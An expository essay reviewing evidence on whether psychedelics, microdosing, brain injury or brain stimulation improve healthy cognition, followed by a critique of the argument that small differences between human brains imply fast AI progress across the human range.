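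Better evidence of a lasting gain comes from patients. Doss, Považan and colleagues (2021), in *Psilocybin therapy increases cognitive and neural flexibility*, gave 24 people with depression two doses of psilocybin along with psychotherapy. The patients repeatedly picked the odd one out of four figures, using feedback to work out whether the rule concerned shape, size or something else. After treatment, they were less likely to keep following the old rule when it changed, and the improvement lasted at least four weeks.

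The study had no placebo group, but ten patients waited eight weeks for treatment and took the test twice beforehand. Their scores did not improve on average, though a modest practice effect could have gone unnoticed in such a small group.

These patients only partly fit the idea of escaping from a rut. Those whose flexibility improved most were not the ones whose depression lifted most, and those whose brain activity became more variable, as measured between two regions, tended to gain less flexibility. Scores on tests of abstract reasoning, attention and holding back a response did not change. Depression often makes thinking more rigid, and Doss and colleagues had no healthy group for comparison, so the gain is best understood as repair. It confirms the widely accepted view that people can think less well when depressed than when healthy.

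*Human brain changes after first psilocybin use* (Lyons, Spriggs and colleagues, including Carhart-Harris, 2026) reports the closest thing to a gain in healthy people. The 28 participants, who had never tried a psychedelic, took 1 mg of psilocybin, too little to have a noticeable effect, and then 25 mg a month later. A month after the larger dose, they made fewer errors than a month after the smaller one when a rule switched to a feature they had been ignoring, such as from shape to colour. The improvement was about half a standard deviation. They were no better at the other stages of the task.

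Everyone took the small dose first, so the better score came on the third attempt at the test. Lyons and colleagues point out that scores had not improved between the first and second attempts, which makes practice a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The study was also exploratory and measured many outcomes without correcting for their number, so one or two could look significant by chance. A trial that randomly assigned people to 25 mg or 1 mg, and gave both groups the test equally often, would show whether the gain is real. Even a real gain would be in one narrow skill, and Mason's volunteers did worse on a different one.

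### Small doses and the local optimum

Slower thinking during a full dose is weak evidence about whether healthy thinking is at a local optimum, because the dose is far too large a change to test this. A lasting improvement afterwards would be consistent with a local optimum, since the annealing picture describes escaping from one. But it would show that the person's earlier habits of thought were not the best their brain could have learned.

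Microdosing is much closer to a small change than a full dose is. People who microdose take roughly a tenth of a normal dose a few times a week, often in the hope of thinking better. *Naturally Derived Psilocybin for Therapeutic Use* describes early studies without a placebo in which microdosers' creativity improved but their fluid intelligence did not.

Szigeti, Kartner and colleagues (2021), in *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing*, found a cheap way to add a placebo. They taught people who already planned to microdose to hide their own drugs in opaque capsules, prepare identical empty ones, and shuffle envelopes of capsules marked with codes that only the researchers could read. After four weeks, the 191 people who finished had improved on several measures of well-being, but those on microdoses improved no more than those on placebo.

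On the days they took a capsule, people on a microdose reported slightly better mood, energy and creativity. These differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for what people thought they had taken. People who believed they had taken a microdose felt better whether or not they were right. Scores on six cognitive tests did not depend on what people had taken or what they thought they had taken.

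More tightly controlled trials have had similar results. In *Multimodal creativity assessments following acute and sustained microdosing of lysergic acid diethylamide*, 80 healthy men took 10 micrograms of LSD or a placebo every third day for six weeks. The men on LSD felt more creative on the days they took it, but objective tests of creativity showed no effect. *Psilocybin, From Ancestral Use to Therapeutic Potential* cites a double-blind trial of small doses of mushrooms that also found no consistent improvement in creativity or cognition.

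A convincing case against a local optimum would need a trial in which healthy, rested people scored higher on a wide range of objective tests after small doses of a psychedelic, without getting worse at anything else and without being able to tell what they had taken. No trial has found this, but the evidence against such a gain is fairly weak. Szigeti and colleagues could not check what was in their volunteers' capsules, and their results are still consistent with a gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is slightly more than the average benefit of methylphenidate.

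## Skills that appear after brain injury or brain stimulation

A few people say that losing part of their brain to an injury gave them a talent they never had before. If they improved without extra practice, that would be evidence of a trade-off in the intact brain, but hardly any of them took a test of the skill before their injury, so nobody knows how much they improved.

### Sudden artists, composers and mathematicians

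The American psychiatrist Darold Treffert called such people acquired savants. A savant has an outstanding skill alongside a disability, and most savants have had both since childhood. An acquired savant develops the skill later, after a head injury, a stroke or dementia.

Jason Padgett is probably the best-known case. He was a futon salesman in Tacoma, Washington, who had dropped out of college. In 2002 two men beat him and gave him a concussion. Afterward he began to see geometric patterns in moving objects and to draw intricate figures by hand, and he later took up mathematics at a community college. He also became afraid of germs and hardly left home for several years.

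Padgett's images are a form of synaesthesia, in which one kind of perception or thought triggers another, and a brain-scanning study supports his account of them. *Serotonergic Hyperactivity as a Potential Factor in Developmental, Acquired and Drug-Induced Synesthesia* notes that synaesthesia after an injury tends to start soon afterwards rather than months later, so practice is an unlikely cause. But seeing shapes is different from being good at mathematics, and Padgett is known for his drawings rather than new theorems. No test shows how well he could have done mathematics before the attack if he had been interested.

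Tony Cicoria, a surgeon, developed a craving for piano music after lightning struck him in 1994, and went on to compose. *The intersection of near-death experiences (NDEs) and traumatic brain injury (TBI)* describes Cicoria as having no musical background, but the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who made the case famous, wrote that Cicoria had taken a few piano lessons as a boy. Sacks also wrote that he practised from four in the morning until work, and again in the evening.

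The abilities lost after a brain injury can be much easier to document than those gained. *Superlative Artistic Abilities in a Patient With Post-traumatic Brain Injury* reports that a 40-year-old man gained new abilities in painting, music, philosophy, public speaking, cooking and performing after an all-terrain vehicle crash. He also lost his sense of smell and had trouble with reading, walking, memory and vision.

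Treffert and Rebedew (2015) analysed a registry of 319 savants whose cases had reached Treffert between 1984 and 2012. Treffert and Ries report that 32 of them were acquired savants. The reports came from relatives, carers, journalists and people who wrote in, and nobody formally corroborated them. The registry's list of skills includes extrasensory perception.

### Artists with dementia

Doctors have more carefully studied people who become artists during frontotemporal dementia, which gradually destroys tissue at the front and sides of the brain. In the 1990s the neurologist Bruce Miller began describing patients who took up painting or music as the disease progressed. *Functional Correlates of Musical and Visual Ability in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Miller, Boone and colleagues, 2000) compared 12 patients who had gained or kept such an ability with 46 who had not. The 12 did better on visual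 tasks and worse on verbal ones. Since all the patients had dementia, this may only mean that the disease had spared the visual skills of those 12.

Miller's group later searched the records of 689 patients to find out how common such cases are. *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023) reports that 17 of them, or 2.5%, had started making visual art, made more of it or changed their style. Only eight of the 17 had no background in art, while seven had shown some interest before and two were already artists.

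Eight of the 17 had the semantic variant of the disease, in which people lose the meanings of words. They made up 6.7% of the 120 patients with this variant, while the other nine made up 1.6% of the remaining 569 patients. If these patients had taken up art by coincidence, the rates should have been similar, so the disease probably contributes. But it could do so without improving anyone's perception or manual skill. Someone who can no longer follow a conversation may turn to painting because it doesn't need words.

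de Souza, Guimarães and colleagues (2014), in *Frontal lobe neurology and the creative mind*, collected 53 published cases of changes in artistic ability after various brain diseases. Only 18 of the patients had newly taken up an art, and in ten cases the person's art got worse. As far as de Souza and colleagues knew, nobody had given any of the patients who improved a standard creativity test, even after the change.

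They also describe a patient of their own, an 83-year-old retired dentist's secretary who began to draw compulsively every day. Twelve professional artists, who did not know she was ill, rated 20 of her drawings. The average score was 6.6 out of 10, but individual artists' averages ranged from 3.2 to 9.6, and one compared the drawings to those of a six-year-old daughter. (Two of the artists have identical scores on every criterion, which looks like a copying error.) Although her language was getting worse, her later drawings scored higher for novelty than her early ones, which daily practice might explain.

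Patients with frontotemporal dementia usually do badly on tests of creativity and artistic skill, so those who become artists are exceptions. In an earlier study by de Souza's group, patients produced fewer ideas than healthy people, and their ideas were less varied and original. In *Performance of patients with frontotemporal lobar degeneration on artistic tasks*, a pilot study, four patients scored lower than ten healthy people.

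### How damage could release a skill

In 1996 the neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur gave the name "paradoxical functional facilitation" to cases where brain damage improves some ability. The usual explanation is that many parts of the brain inhibit one another, so damage to one part can let another do more.

The clearest demonstration that brain injury can release a suppressed ability comes from experiments on cats in the 1960s. James Sprague removed the visual cortex on one side of the brain, and the cats stopped responding to anything on the opposite side of their view. When he then damaged a midbrain structure on the intact side, they began to respond again, apparently because the second injury removed a signal that was suppressing the midbrain on the damaged side. This restored an ability the cats had before the experiment, but did not give them better vision than a healthy cat.

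Friedberg and colleagues looked for something similar in their artists. For each patient, they identified the areas that had shrunk most, then used scans of healthy people to find which other areas tend to be quiet when those are active. For all 17 artists, these other areas included a region at the back of the brain that helps with visual imagery, so losing the frontal and temporal tissue might have freed this region to do more. But the analysis also identified this region in 45 of the 51 patients who had not become artists, and a direct comparison found no difference between the groups. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that freeing the region leads to art only in people with some hidden talent or encouraging surroundings.

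One of the artists had a brain scan before she started painting and another 14 months later. Activity had increased in the visual region, which fits the theory, but painting every day could have had the same effect. De Souza and colleagues also challenge the theory with cases in which patients' art improved after damage to the back of the brain, or with no sign of frontal problems.

### Frontal patients and matchsticks

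The best controlled evidence for release comes from a puzzle in which matchsticks spell out a false sum in Roman numerals, and the solver has to make it true by moving one stick. For example, IV = III + III becomes VI = III + III if the I moves to the other side of the V. VI = VI + VI is much harder. The solver has to turn the upright stick of the plus sign on its side, which gives VI = VI = VI. Most people never consider this because they assume a plus sign has to stay a plus sign.

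Reverberi, Toraldo and colleagues (2005), in *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex?*, reasoned that the outer part of the frontal lobes narrows the options a person considers, so people with damage there should be more likely to find unusual solutions. They gave the puzzles to 35 patients, each with a single area of brain damage, and to 23 healthy people. Of the patients with damage to the outer frontal lobes, 82% solved the hardest type, compared with 43% of the healthy people.

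The theory had predicted this surprising result, but it rests on very few people. If 17 of the 35 patients had damage in the relevant area, 82% would be 14 of them. If three of those 14 had failed, the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

Even if the effect is real, narrowing the options is usually sensible. Suppose a puzzle has 20 possible moves and someone's experience narrows these to the 5 most promising. If the answer is among those 5, trying them in random order takes 3 attempts on average, compared with 10.5 for trying all 20. Considering every move is better only on trick questions, where the answer is one of the other 15.

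Frontal damage does not improve reasoning in general. A study of a large sample of patients found that a network in the right frontal lobe is critical for reasoning (Express & Star, 2025). Patients with damage to that lobe made around 15% more mistakes on verbal analogies and logic puzzles than other patients and healthy people, according to *Brain damage study leads to new discovery*.

### Stimulating healthy brains

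Allan Snyder, an Australian scientist, thinks everyone has savant skills. In *Explaining and inducing savant skills* (2009), Snyder argues that healthy brains take in a lot of raw detail but keep it out of awareness, and that savants can access it because this inhibition has failed. If so, briefly suppressing the relevant part of a healthy person's brain should temporarily give them savant skills.

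Snyder tried to induce savant-like skills with magnetic pulses, which can reduce activity in the area under the coil for some minutes. In 2003 his team applied them to the left front and side of the brain in 11 men. Four of the men changed the way they drew, but the group's drawing did not systematically improve. In 2006 the team asked 12 people to estimate how many dots had flashed on a screen, and 10 of them became more accurate after the pulses. Robyn Young and colleagues independently reported savant-like improvements in 5 of 17 people. These experiments were very small, and estimating the number of dots falls far short of what famous savants can do.

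Snyder and Richard Chi then switched to passing a weak electric current between two pads on the scalp, which makes brain cells slightly more active under one pad and slightly less active under the other. Their first study, *Facilitate Insight by Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation* (2011), used the matchstick puzzles. People practised one type until it became a habit, then faced a type that needed a different trick. Only 10% of people had managed this switch in earlier work. When the current damped activity in the left temporal lobe and boosted it in the right, 60% solved the new type, compared with 20% of those who had a sham treatment.

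In 2012 Chi and Snyder gave volunteers the nine-dot problem, in which people have to join a square of nine dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. The lines must run outside the square, which almost nobody thinks of unaided. None of the volunteers solved the problem before brain stimulation, but 14 of 33 solved it with stimulation.

Effects this large should be easy to repeat. In *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe*, Aihara, Ogawa and colleagues (2017) tested 63 people with both real and sham stimulation, at least a week apart. One group had the pads arranged as in Chi and Snyder's experiment, and the other had only the right side stimulated. Neither group did significantly better on matchstick problems or a word puzzle.

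Word-puzzle scores were slightly lower with real stimulation than with sham. The 57 people in the analysis solved 36 of 114 matchstick problems with real stimulation and 29 of 114 with sham. A small benefit is therefore still possible, and Aihara and colleagues call the matchstick result inconclusive. But some of the problems required changing a plus, minus or equals sign, much like those in the 2011 study, and only three people solved one of these with real stimulation. At Chi and Snyder's rate of 60%, 34 people would have done so. The new problems, which used ordinary numerals, may have been harder, but the effect reported in 2011 was probably much too large.

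*Relaxing learned constraints through cathodal tDCS on the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (2017) came closer to imitating Reverberi's patients, because it damped activity in the outer part of the left frontal lobe. Volunteers got better at matchstick problems that required breaking a habit, but worse at those that required holding more in mind. If this holds up, it is a trade-off within a single type of puzzle. A person who could switch the filter off only for problems that require breaking a habit would do better than either group, so better timing might still improve performance.

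### How many injuries, how few savants

Hoffmann, King and Ross (2026), in *Traumatic brain injury and neurological stealth syndromes*, put the number of mild brain injuries worldwide at 55.9 million a year, and write that 30–50% of people with one still have symptoms after six months, which would be 17 to 28 million people a year. At 55.9 million injuries a year, there would have been almost 1.6 billion over the 28 years in which Treffert collected cases, or one recorded acquired savant for every 49 million injuries. Treffert must have missed most cases, but even if there were a thousand for every one he heard of, the rate would be one in 49,000 injuries.

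With so many injuries, coincidence alone could account for every case in the registry. Suppose that each year 1 adult in 10,000 develops a consuming new passion for art, music or mathematics for reasons unrelated to brain injury. Then about 5,600 people would do so in the year after a brain injury, and many of them would credit the injury. Over 28 years, that would be about 157,000 people. If one in 5,000 of them came to Treffert's attention, the registry would contain 31 acquired savants, almost exactly the number it has, even if no injury had improved anyone's abilities.

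The 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess, but such passions do arise without an injury. Treffert and Ries describe 11 "sudden savants" who developed one with no obvious cause. A 43-year-old estate agent woke one night with an urgent need to draw triangles, and three months later had finished 15 pieces. This evidence, too, comes from people's own written accounts. One man, whom the study did not count among the 11, remembered speaking perfect German for 15 to 20 minutes in the 1980s and then losing the ability.

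Choosing which skill to report can mislead too. Suppose an injury lowers each of 20 unrelated skills by 0.5 SDs on average, but the change varies from skill to skill with an SD of 0.5. Any one skill has a 2.3% chance of rising by 0.5 SDs or more, but about 37% of patients would have at least one skill that rose that much. A case report about that skill would describe a gain in someone who had got worse at most of the others.

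Doctors who look hard for new talents will find more of them. Hoffmann and colleagues credit 9 of 73 patients at a specialist clinic with unusually high or "superlative" abilities, including stand-up comedy, fluency in five languages and, in one case, clairvoyance. Hoffmann also co-wrote the report on the man in the all-terrain vehicle. If that rate held for all mild brain injuries, they would produce nearly seven million such people worldwide every year.

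### Obsession, trade-off or hidden talent

Practice probably explains much of these new skills. In de Souza's review, 9 of the 11 people with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, including the new patient, had compulsions or obsessions. Didic's *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* describes a more recent patient. Four of Treffert and Ries's 11 sudden savants spent eight hours a day on their new skill, and ten kept improving. Eight hours a day for three months is about 720 hours, or 14 years of weekly one-hour lessons. An injury that made someone practise this much could produce a real artist without making the brain any better at learning to draw. It would show that most people never find out how well they could draw, but not that their brains are short of an optimum.

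Alternatively, the gain may be real but come with a loss in other abilities. The registry can't show this, because Treffert and Rebedew left out 44 people who had no disability, so everyone in it has one by definition. Reverberi's patients are better evidence, since the same loss of control that helped them with the puzzle would be a handicap in most other situations. If so, the healthy brain is not optimal for trick puzzles but may still have the best overall balance of abilities.

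Luria's patient Shereshevskii, who had no known injury, is the classic example of someone whose ability was so strong that it hindered him. He was a newspaper reporter in Moscow who never took notes, and Luria tested him on and off for about thirty years from the 1920s. He remembered words and numbers by the vivid images, and often colours and tastes, that each one called up. Luria once gave him a table of numbers that began 1 2 3 4, then 2 3 4 5, then 3 4 5 6. Shereshevskii memorised it image by image without noticing the pattern. He had trouble following stories because each word set off its own image, and he tried to forget things by writing them down and burning the paper.

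Luria may have exaggerated how effortless Shereshevskii's feats of memory were. Shereshevskii became a professional memory performer, and a relative recalled that he trained for hours before his shows, as the writer Reed Johnson reported in 2017. We also can't tell from one case whether the powerful memory caused the weak grasp of patterns or merely came with it.

Only a hidden talent that appears without any loss of other abilities would be strong evidence that the healthy brain is well below its best. To show this, researchers would need to test many abilities before the damage and again soon after it, before the person had time to practise.

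Surgeons who treat epilepsy often remove the front part of one temporal lobe, the region that Chi and Snyder targeted, and psychologists routinely test the patients before and after. Elisabeth Sherman and colleagues pooled the results in 2011. After surgery on the left side, about 44% of patients got worse at verbal memory and about 34% at naming objects. Few patients' IQs changed. About 27% became more fluent at producing words, but surgery also stops or reduces many patients' seizures, so their brains may have been recovering from the disease. The tests don't cover drawing or composing, so they could have missed new artistic skills, but they give no sign that losing this tissue makes people better at thinking in general.

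## The argument from small brain differences to easy gains in AI

No drug, psychedelic or injury has reliably made healthy people much better at thinking. Yet people who have had none of these differ enormously in what they can do, although their brains look much alike. The argument from variation starts from that contrast and ends with a forecast about machines, in five steps:

1. Human brains are nearly identical.
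2. Their performance differs greatly.
3. So small changes to a mind can yield large gains.
4. AI developers can find comparable changes.
5. So AI will cross the human range, the span from weak to best human performers, quickly and with little effort.

The first step is true of anatomy. Two unrelated people also share about 999 of every 1,000 letters of their DNA, but that still leaves roughly three million differences. The later steps are more doubtful.

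### Einstein and the village idiot

The best-known source of the argument is a chart that Yudkowsky used in lectures and described in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). People usually picture intelligence as a scale from the village idiot to Einstein. Yudkowsky's chart instead puts a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end of a line that continues far to the right. He places the two humans close together because their brains have the same parts, with perhaps a few small genetic adjustments in Einstein's favour, and he adds that a chimp couldn't tell which was which.

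The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. This astonished Yudkowsky, who had reserved that end for things like a planet-sized computer. The essay's main evidence that minds could go so far beyond Einstein is that evolution shaped human brains for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, so they do science very inefficiently. For example, multiplying two three-digit numbers in your head takes full concentration and trillions of active connections. That is good evidence of room for improvement in arithmetic, but weaker evidence about choosing a research problem, where no cheap machine had outdone people by 2008.

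Yudkowsky therefore uses the chart to claim that people are close together in design and that there is a lot of room above them. The essay doesn't discuss how fast AI will move along the line. Slate Star Codex does, suggesting that if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day. Matthew Barnett's *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* (2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom making the same point: "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station."

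Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose the line is 1,000 kilometres long and the human range takes up one kilometre of it. An AI that advances one metre a day would take almost three years to cross the human range, no matter how much of the line lies beyond it. Now suppose the line ends ten metres past Einstein. An AI that advances one kilometre a day would cross the human range in a day and reach the end of the line almost immediately afterwards.

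The chart also measures distance by how much two brains differ, whereas a forecast of speed needs a distance in work. AI Impacts proposes a suitable measure, the difficulty of building a machine with a given level of intelligence. Two minds could be very similar in design and still be decades apart by that measure. (Yudkowsky reassessed the chart in 2025, when there was much more AI progress to compare it with.)

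### How wide the human range is

Shockley (1957), *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, supports the claim that performance differs greatly. It counted scientists' publications and found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. Running speeds differ far less. The publication rates roughly followed a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms formed a bell curve.

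Shockley's explanation was that many small advantages multiply. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* describes one of his models, in which a scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper. They include finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and persisting when a journal asks for changes. If the chances of clearing each hurdle multiply, somebody who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight will publish 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as many papers. A fifty-fold gap requires only a 63% advantage at each hurdle.

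This is probably the best case for the idea that small changes bring large gains. But it requires eight changes, all in the right direction, and persistence with journals has little to do with intelligence. Readers of the same discussion also suggest a rival explanation, the Matthew effect, in which early success brings grants and collaborators, which bring more success. Two equally able scientists could then end up with very different levels of success because one had a lucky first year.

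Competitions remove some of that luck, because everyone faces the same questions on the same day. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports that 4,335 North American undergraduates took the 2025 exam, with a top score of 110 out of 120 and a median of 2. These were mostly people who like mathematics enough to spend a Saturday on it, so the gap between the winner and an average adult must be even wider.

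The winner's score was 55 times the median student's, but that ratio depends on how hard the examiners made the paper, so it doesn't show that the winner was 55 times as good. If the organisers had added 100 points' worth of easy questions that nearly everybody could answer, the scores would have been 210 and 102, a ratio of about two to one, with no change in anyone's ability. A student who scores zero on the Putnam has solved none of these particular problems but may still have mathematical ability.

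Programmers are a useful case because their performance can be measured in time, which does have a true zero. The idea of the "10x programmer" goes back to a 1968 study of professionals with an average of seven years' experience. According to Construx's *Individual Productivity Variation in Software Development*, the slowest took about 20 times as long as the fastest to write a program and more than 25 times as long to debug it. Jørgensen reanalysed those data in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, using groups of four or five people who had done the same task in the same programming environment. The ratio of slowest to fastest fell to about 4 to 1.

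Such ratios can depend heavily on group size. If productivity is log-normal and the best of five programmers is typically four times as fast as the worst, then the best of a hundred drawn from the same population will typically be about 20 times as fast as the worst. Both ratios are correct, but the larger one compares two very unusual people.

Jørgensen therefore prefers measures that include every developer. Across four datasets covering 21 programming tasks, the faster half of the developers were on average 2.44 times as productive as the slower half. About 30% of the variance was within individuals, meaning that the same person did relatively well on one task and badly on another. Larger gaps appear in real workplaces. Jørgensen describes a company where a quarter of almost 200 programmers completed 77% of the tasks over 12 years. That makes them about ten times as productive as the rest,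 but some of the others worked on the system only part-time.

Differences are smaller in many ordinary jobs. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) reviews research in several fields and finds that the top 10% of workers in such jobs produce about a quarter of the output, so each produces roughly three times as much as the average worker in the other 90%. At the other extreme, about 1% of the founders in one group of start-ups held 80% of the total value. The review notes that luck can also produce a few huge winners, as in a lottery where every ticket has the same chance. Luck can't explain all the differences in science, because school pupils' scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict how much they later publish.

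We also can't tell from people's output how far apart they are compared with other animals. Slate Star Codex tries a measure of brain size adjusted for body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. Chimps score five times as high as mice, and humans three times as high as chimps, so the gap between mice and chimps is larger as a ratio, but the gap between chimps and humans is larger in points, at 5 against 2. Nobody knows which comparison, if either, reflects the differences in intelligence.

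### Brains and training

Even a perfect measure of performance would mix the effects of brains and training. According to an article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, none of the studies cited as evidence for the 10x programmer controlled for training or expertise. Barnett makes the same point with chess. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen could wear a blindfold and still easily beat Barnett, but Carlsen has played for hours a day since he was five, and Barnett has hardly played at all. Barnett thinks people differ much less in how well they can learn than in what they have learned.

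Some laboratory evidence supports this for one kind of learning. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments in which people gradually learned a pattern of movements without being taught it. Everyone learned, but nobody learned consistently faster than anyone else. The same people differed consistently in working memory and processing speed, which matter more for following a proof.

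The neuroscience essay *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) takes the opposite view of talent. Its author had good visual imagery and picked up other skills that need nimble fingers, but could never learn to draw and fell behind classmates who had started at the same level. The essay argues that children notice what they learn fastest and practise it more, so a small difference in learning speed grows. For example, a child who learns to draw 10% faster than a friend might enjoy it and practise for ten hours a week while the friend practises for two. The first child would then make 5.5 times as much progress, mostly because of the extra hours.

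This matters because step 3 attributes differences in people's performance to small differences between their minds, and ten years of studying number theory is a large change to a mind. To the extent that practice explains the range in performance, it implies that AI developers should train their systems on more and better material, which they already know. But practice can't explain all of it, because some of the variation in test scores is genetic.

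### Rocket cars and dead brains

Grace accepts that people differ widely in ability but denies that this makes minds easy to improve. In her analogy, the fastest rocket cars in a yard may be the ones with nothing broken, and the same may be true of the best human thinkers. If so, the difference between Einstein and the village idiot shows how much a fault can impair a mind, rather than how much a better design can improve one.

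A combination lock shows why a small difference needn't mean a small amount of work. Suppose a lock opens at 471936 and is set to 471836. Someone who knows that only one digit is wrong needs to try at most 54 combinations, because each of the six digits has nine alternatives. Someone who starts with the lock at 205518 and knows nothing about the code may have to try nearly a million. A person with an impairment is like the first lock, because their brain already contains nearly all of a working design, while an early AI is like the second. The second search is no shorter because some wrong codes are only one digit away from the right one.

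Grace also gives the example of a dead person's brain, which can look almost the same as a living one but can do nothing. If a small difference between two brains implied that engineers could quickly close the gap in ability, AI should have advanced quickly from the level of a dead human to that of a living one. Instead, it passed the level of a dead human as soon as it could do anything, and took decades to get near that of a living one.

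A reader objected that dead brains differ from living ones in the most important respect, the movement of electrical signals. Grace agreed, and replied that clever and less clever brains must also differ in important ways that their visible structure doesn't show. The reply is fair, but if the important differences are invisible at the scale of whole brain regions, then nobody on either side knows whether brains are "nearly identical" in the sense the argument needs.

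Barnett's version of Grace's objection uses 100 identical machines that make widgets. Somebody breaks a different part in each, after which some machines stop, some slow down and some carry on as before because the broken part didn't matter. If an intact machine makes 100 widgets an hour, the damaged ones might make anything from 0 to 100. Despite this wide variation, repairing a machine can't raise its output above 100.

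Barnett expects people with no harmful mutations to have very similar abilities, but adds that no such people exist. That leaves more room for improvement than the widget machine example suggests. If each person carries hundreds of mildly harmful mutations, repairing them all could produce a brain well beyond Einstein's. Small changes to a human mind might then bring large gains. But those changes would repair an existing design, which doesn't show whether AI developers can do anything similar.

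### Is the difference really damage?

In Slate Star Codex, Alexander usually likes mutation-load explanations but doubts that this one goes far enough. Harmful mutations explain why people vary, but not why the variation should be large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person, which took evolution tens of millions of years to produce. A fault can remove any amount of the ability a brain's design provides, even all of it, as in a dead brain. That explains severe impairments, but Alexander's puzzle is about ordinary healthy adults, whose brains all work well enough to hold a conversation.

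Slate Star Codex suggests several other explanations. One is that human brains are built for tasks like swinging through trees, so most people play chess by a slow, roundabout method. They are like a child whose powerful computer is locked so that it runs only the building game *Minecraft*. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of the game's blocks, and it does a few sums a second on a machine capable of billions. Strong chess players might have brains that use their hardware more directly. People would then differ in how much of their brain's capacity they can use for chess, rather than in the capacity itself. Slate Star Codex notes a problem with this explanation: people also differ widely at driving, which mostly involves recognising objects and moving around them, and brains should be well equipped for that.

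The explanation Alexander finds most successful is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even a modest fraction of human ability is a lot. Suppose mice score 10 on some scale for all animals, chimps 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The faults that separate the village idiot from Einstein could lower a score by 150 points, and the village idiot would still be well ahead of any chimp. An AI project that took five years to reach 20 points would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's 200 at the same pace.

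But Alexander points out that this explanation is also worrying. If evolution took apes from 20 to 200 points in a few million years, intelligence must be fairly easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more hydrogen. A wide human range would therefore give AI further to go, but it would also suggest that AI could improve faster. Because the numbers on the scale are invented, we can't use them to judge which effect is larger.

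Grace's car analogy leaves out the possibility that some cars might be faster because their owners have tuned them to burn more fuel, not because the others are broken. Common genetic variants account for more of the measured differences in cognitive traits than rare ones do, and a variant that half the population carries seems unlikely to be a fault. Many of these variants may instead be trade-offs that improve one trait but worsen another. If so, the best thinkers have something that others lack, and step 3 is stronger than Grace allows. Each variant has a tiny effect, though, so a large gain would mean changing thousands of them.

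### Does AI have a finished design to repair?

The reader who objected to Grace's dead-brain example also asked whether computers might quickly become better instances of the design they already have. Software can certainly be a poor instance of a good design, and a single number can make it one. Suppose a program is looking for the lowest point of the curve y = w², which is at w = 0, and starts from w = 100. At each step it replaces w with

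w − a × 2w,

where a is a setting called the learning rate. With a = 0.4, w shrinks by 80% at every step and is about 0.00001 after ten steps. With a = 0.01, it is still about 82. With a = 1.1, the program overshoots by more each time and ends up at about 619. The three programs differ in one number, and only one of them works.

Real training runs have many such settings, and they also have bugs. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy warned in 2019 that a neural network with a mistake in its code will often still train but perform slightly worse, so its developers may never notice. Such a system is much like Grace's car with the broken fuel tank.

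Grace replied that the state of the art is by definition the best AI anyone has built, and that with so much effort going into the field, it would be strange if people had a good design but had built only broken versions that were easy to fix. This is a strong reply, but something like this has happened. For about two years, leading developers built language models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. In 2022 a team at DeepMind corrected this with Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text, with about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on a broad exam of 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher.

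That gain didn't require a new kind of network, so small changes to an AI system can matter a good deal. But finding the right balance took a lot of work, and the team trained more than 400 smaller models to do it. A repair of this kind also works only once. If bad settings waste 60% of a developer's computation, fixing them has the same effect as having 2.5 times the computation, but after that there is no waste left to remove. Whether an AI goes from weak to brilliant by repairs alone depends on how good its design already is, and developers don't know that in advance.

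An AI company that is a year behind its rivals can reasonably suspect that its model has faults, because better systems already exist. It can compare its methods with published work and catch up quickly. The leading company has no better AI system to study. Human brains might have served as one, but nobody understands the brain's design well enough to copy it, and in fields such as mathematics the best AI systems have now solved problems that no human who tried had been able to solve.

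AI systems also seem to lack the kind of variation found among people. Developers start a network from random numbers, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* considers whether this could give networks individual talents, like people's. Its author has not noticed much sign of it, but knows of no systematic study. If the results of different runs vary with an SD of 1%, training ten models and keeping the best would gain only about 1.5%, at ten times the cost. Developers can then make any number of exact copies of that model, but copying doesn't improve it.

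So the comparison with human brains gives developers little reason to expect easy fixes in frontier AI systems. But it doesn't imply that progress will be slow, because developers can also use more computation, collect better training data or invent new methods, and the differences between people don't limit how well those work.

### How far human variation should move a forecast

AI Impacts makes a general point about evidence of this kind: nobody should infer much from an observation that they would have expected anyway. Harmful mutations and unequal schooling would make people differ whether minds were easy to improve or not. Probabilities make the point more exact. Suppose wide variation is 95% likely if large gains are easy to find and 80% likely if they are hard to find, and that someone starts out thinking the two equally likely. After learning that people vary widely, that person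 should put the chance that gains are easy at

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54.

Someone who started at 10% should move to about 12%. The figures of 95% and 80% are guesses, and the second matters most.

| Chance of wide variation if gains are hard | Chance that gains are easy, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 95% | 50% |

Wide variation in human intelligence is strong evidence for easy gains in AI only if that variation would be quite surprising if gains were hard to find. This is difficult to believe, because something as complicated as a brain can go wrong in many ways, and those faults could produce wide variation in either case.

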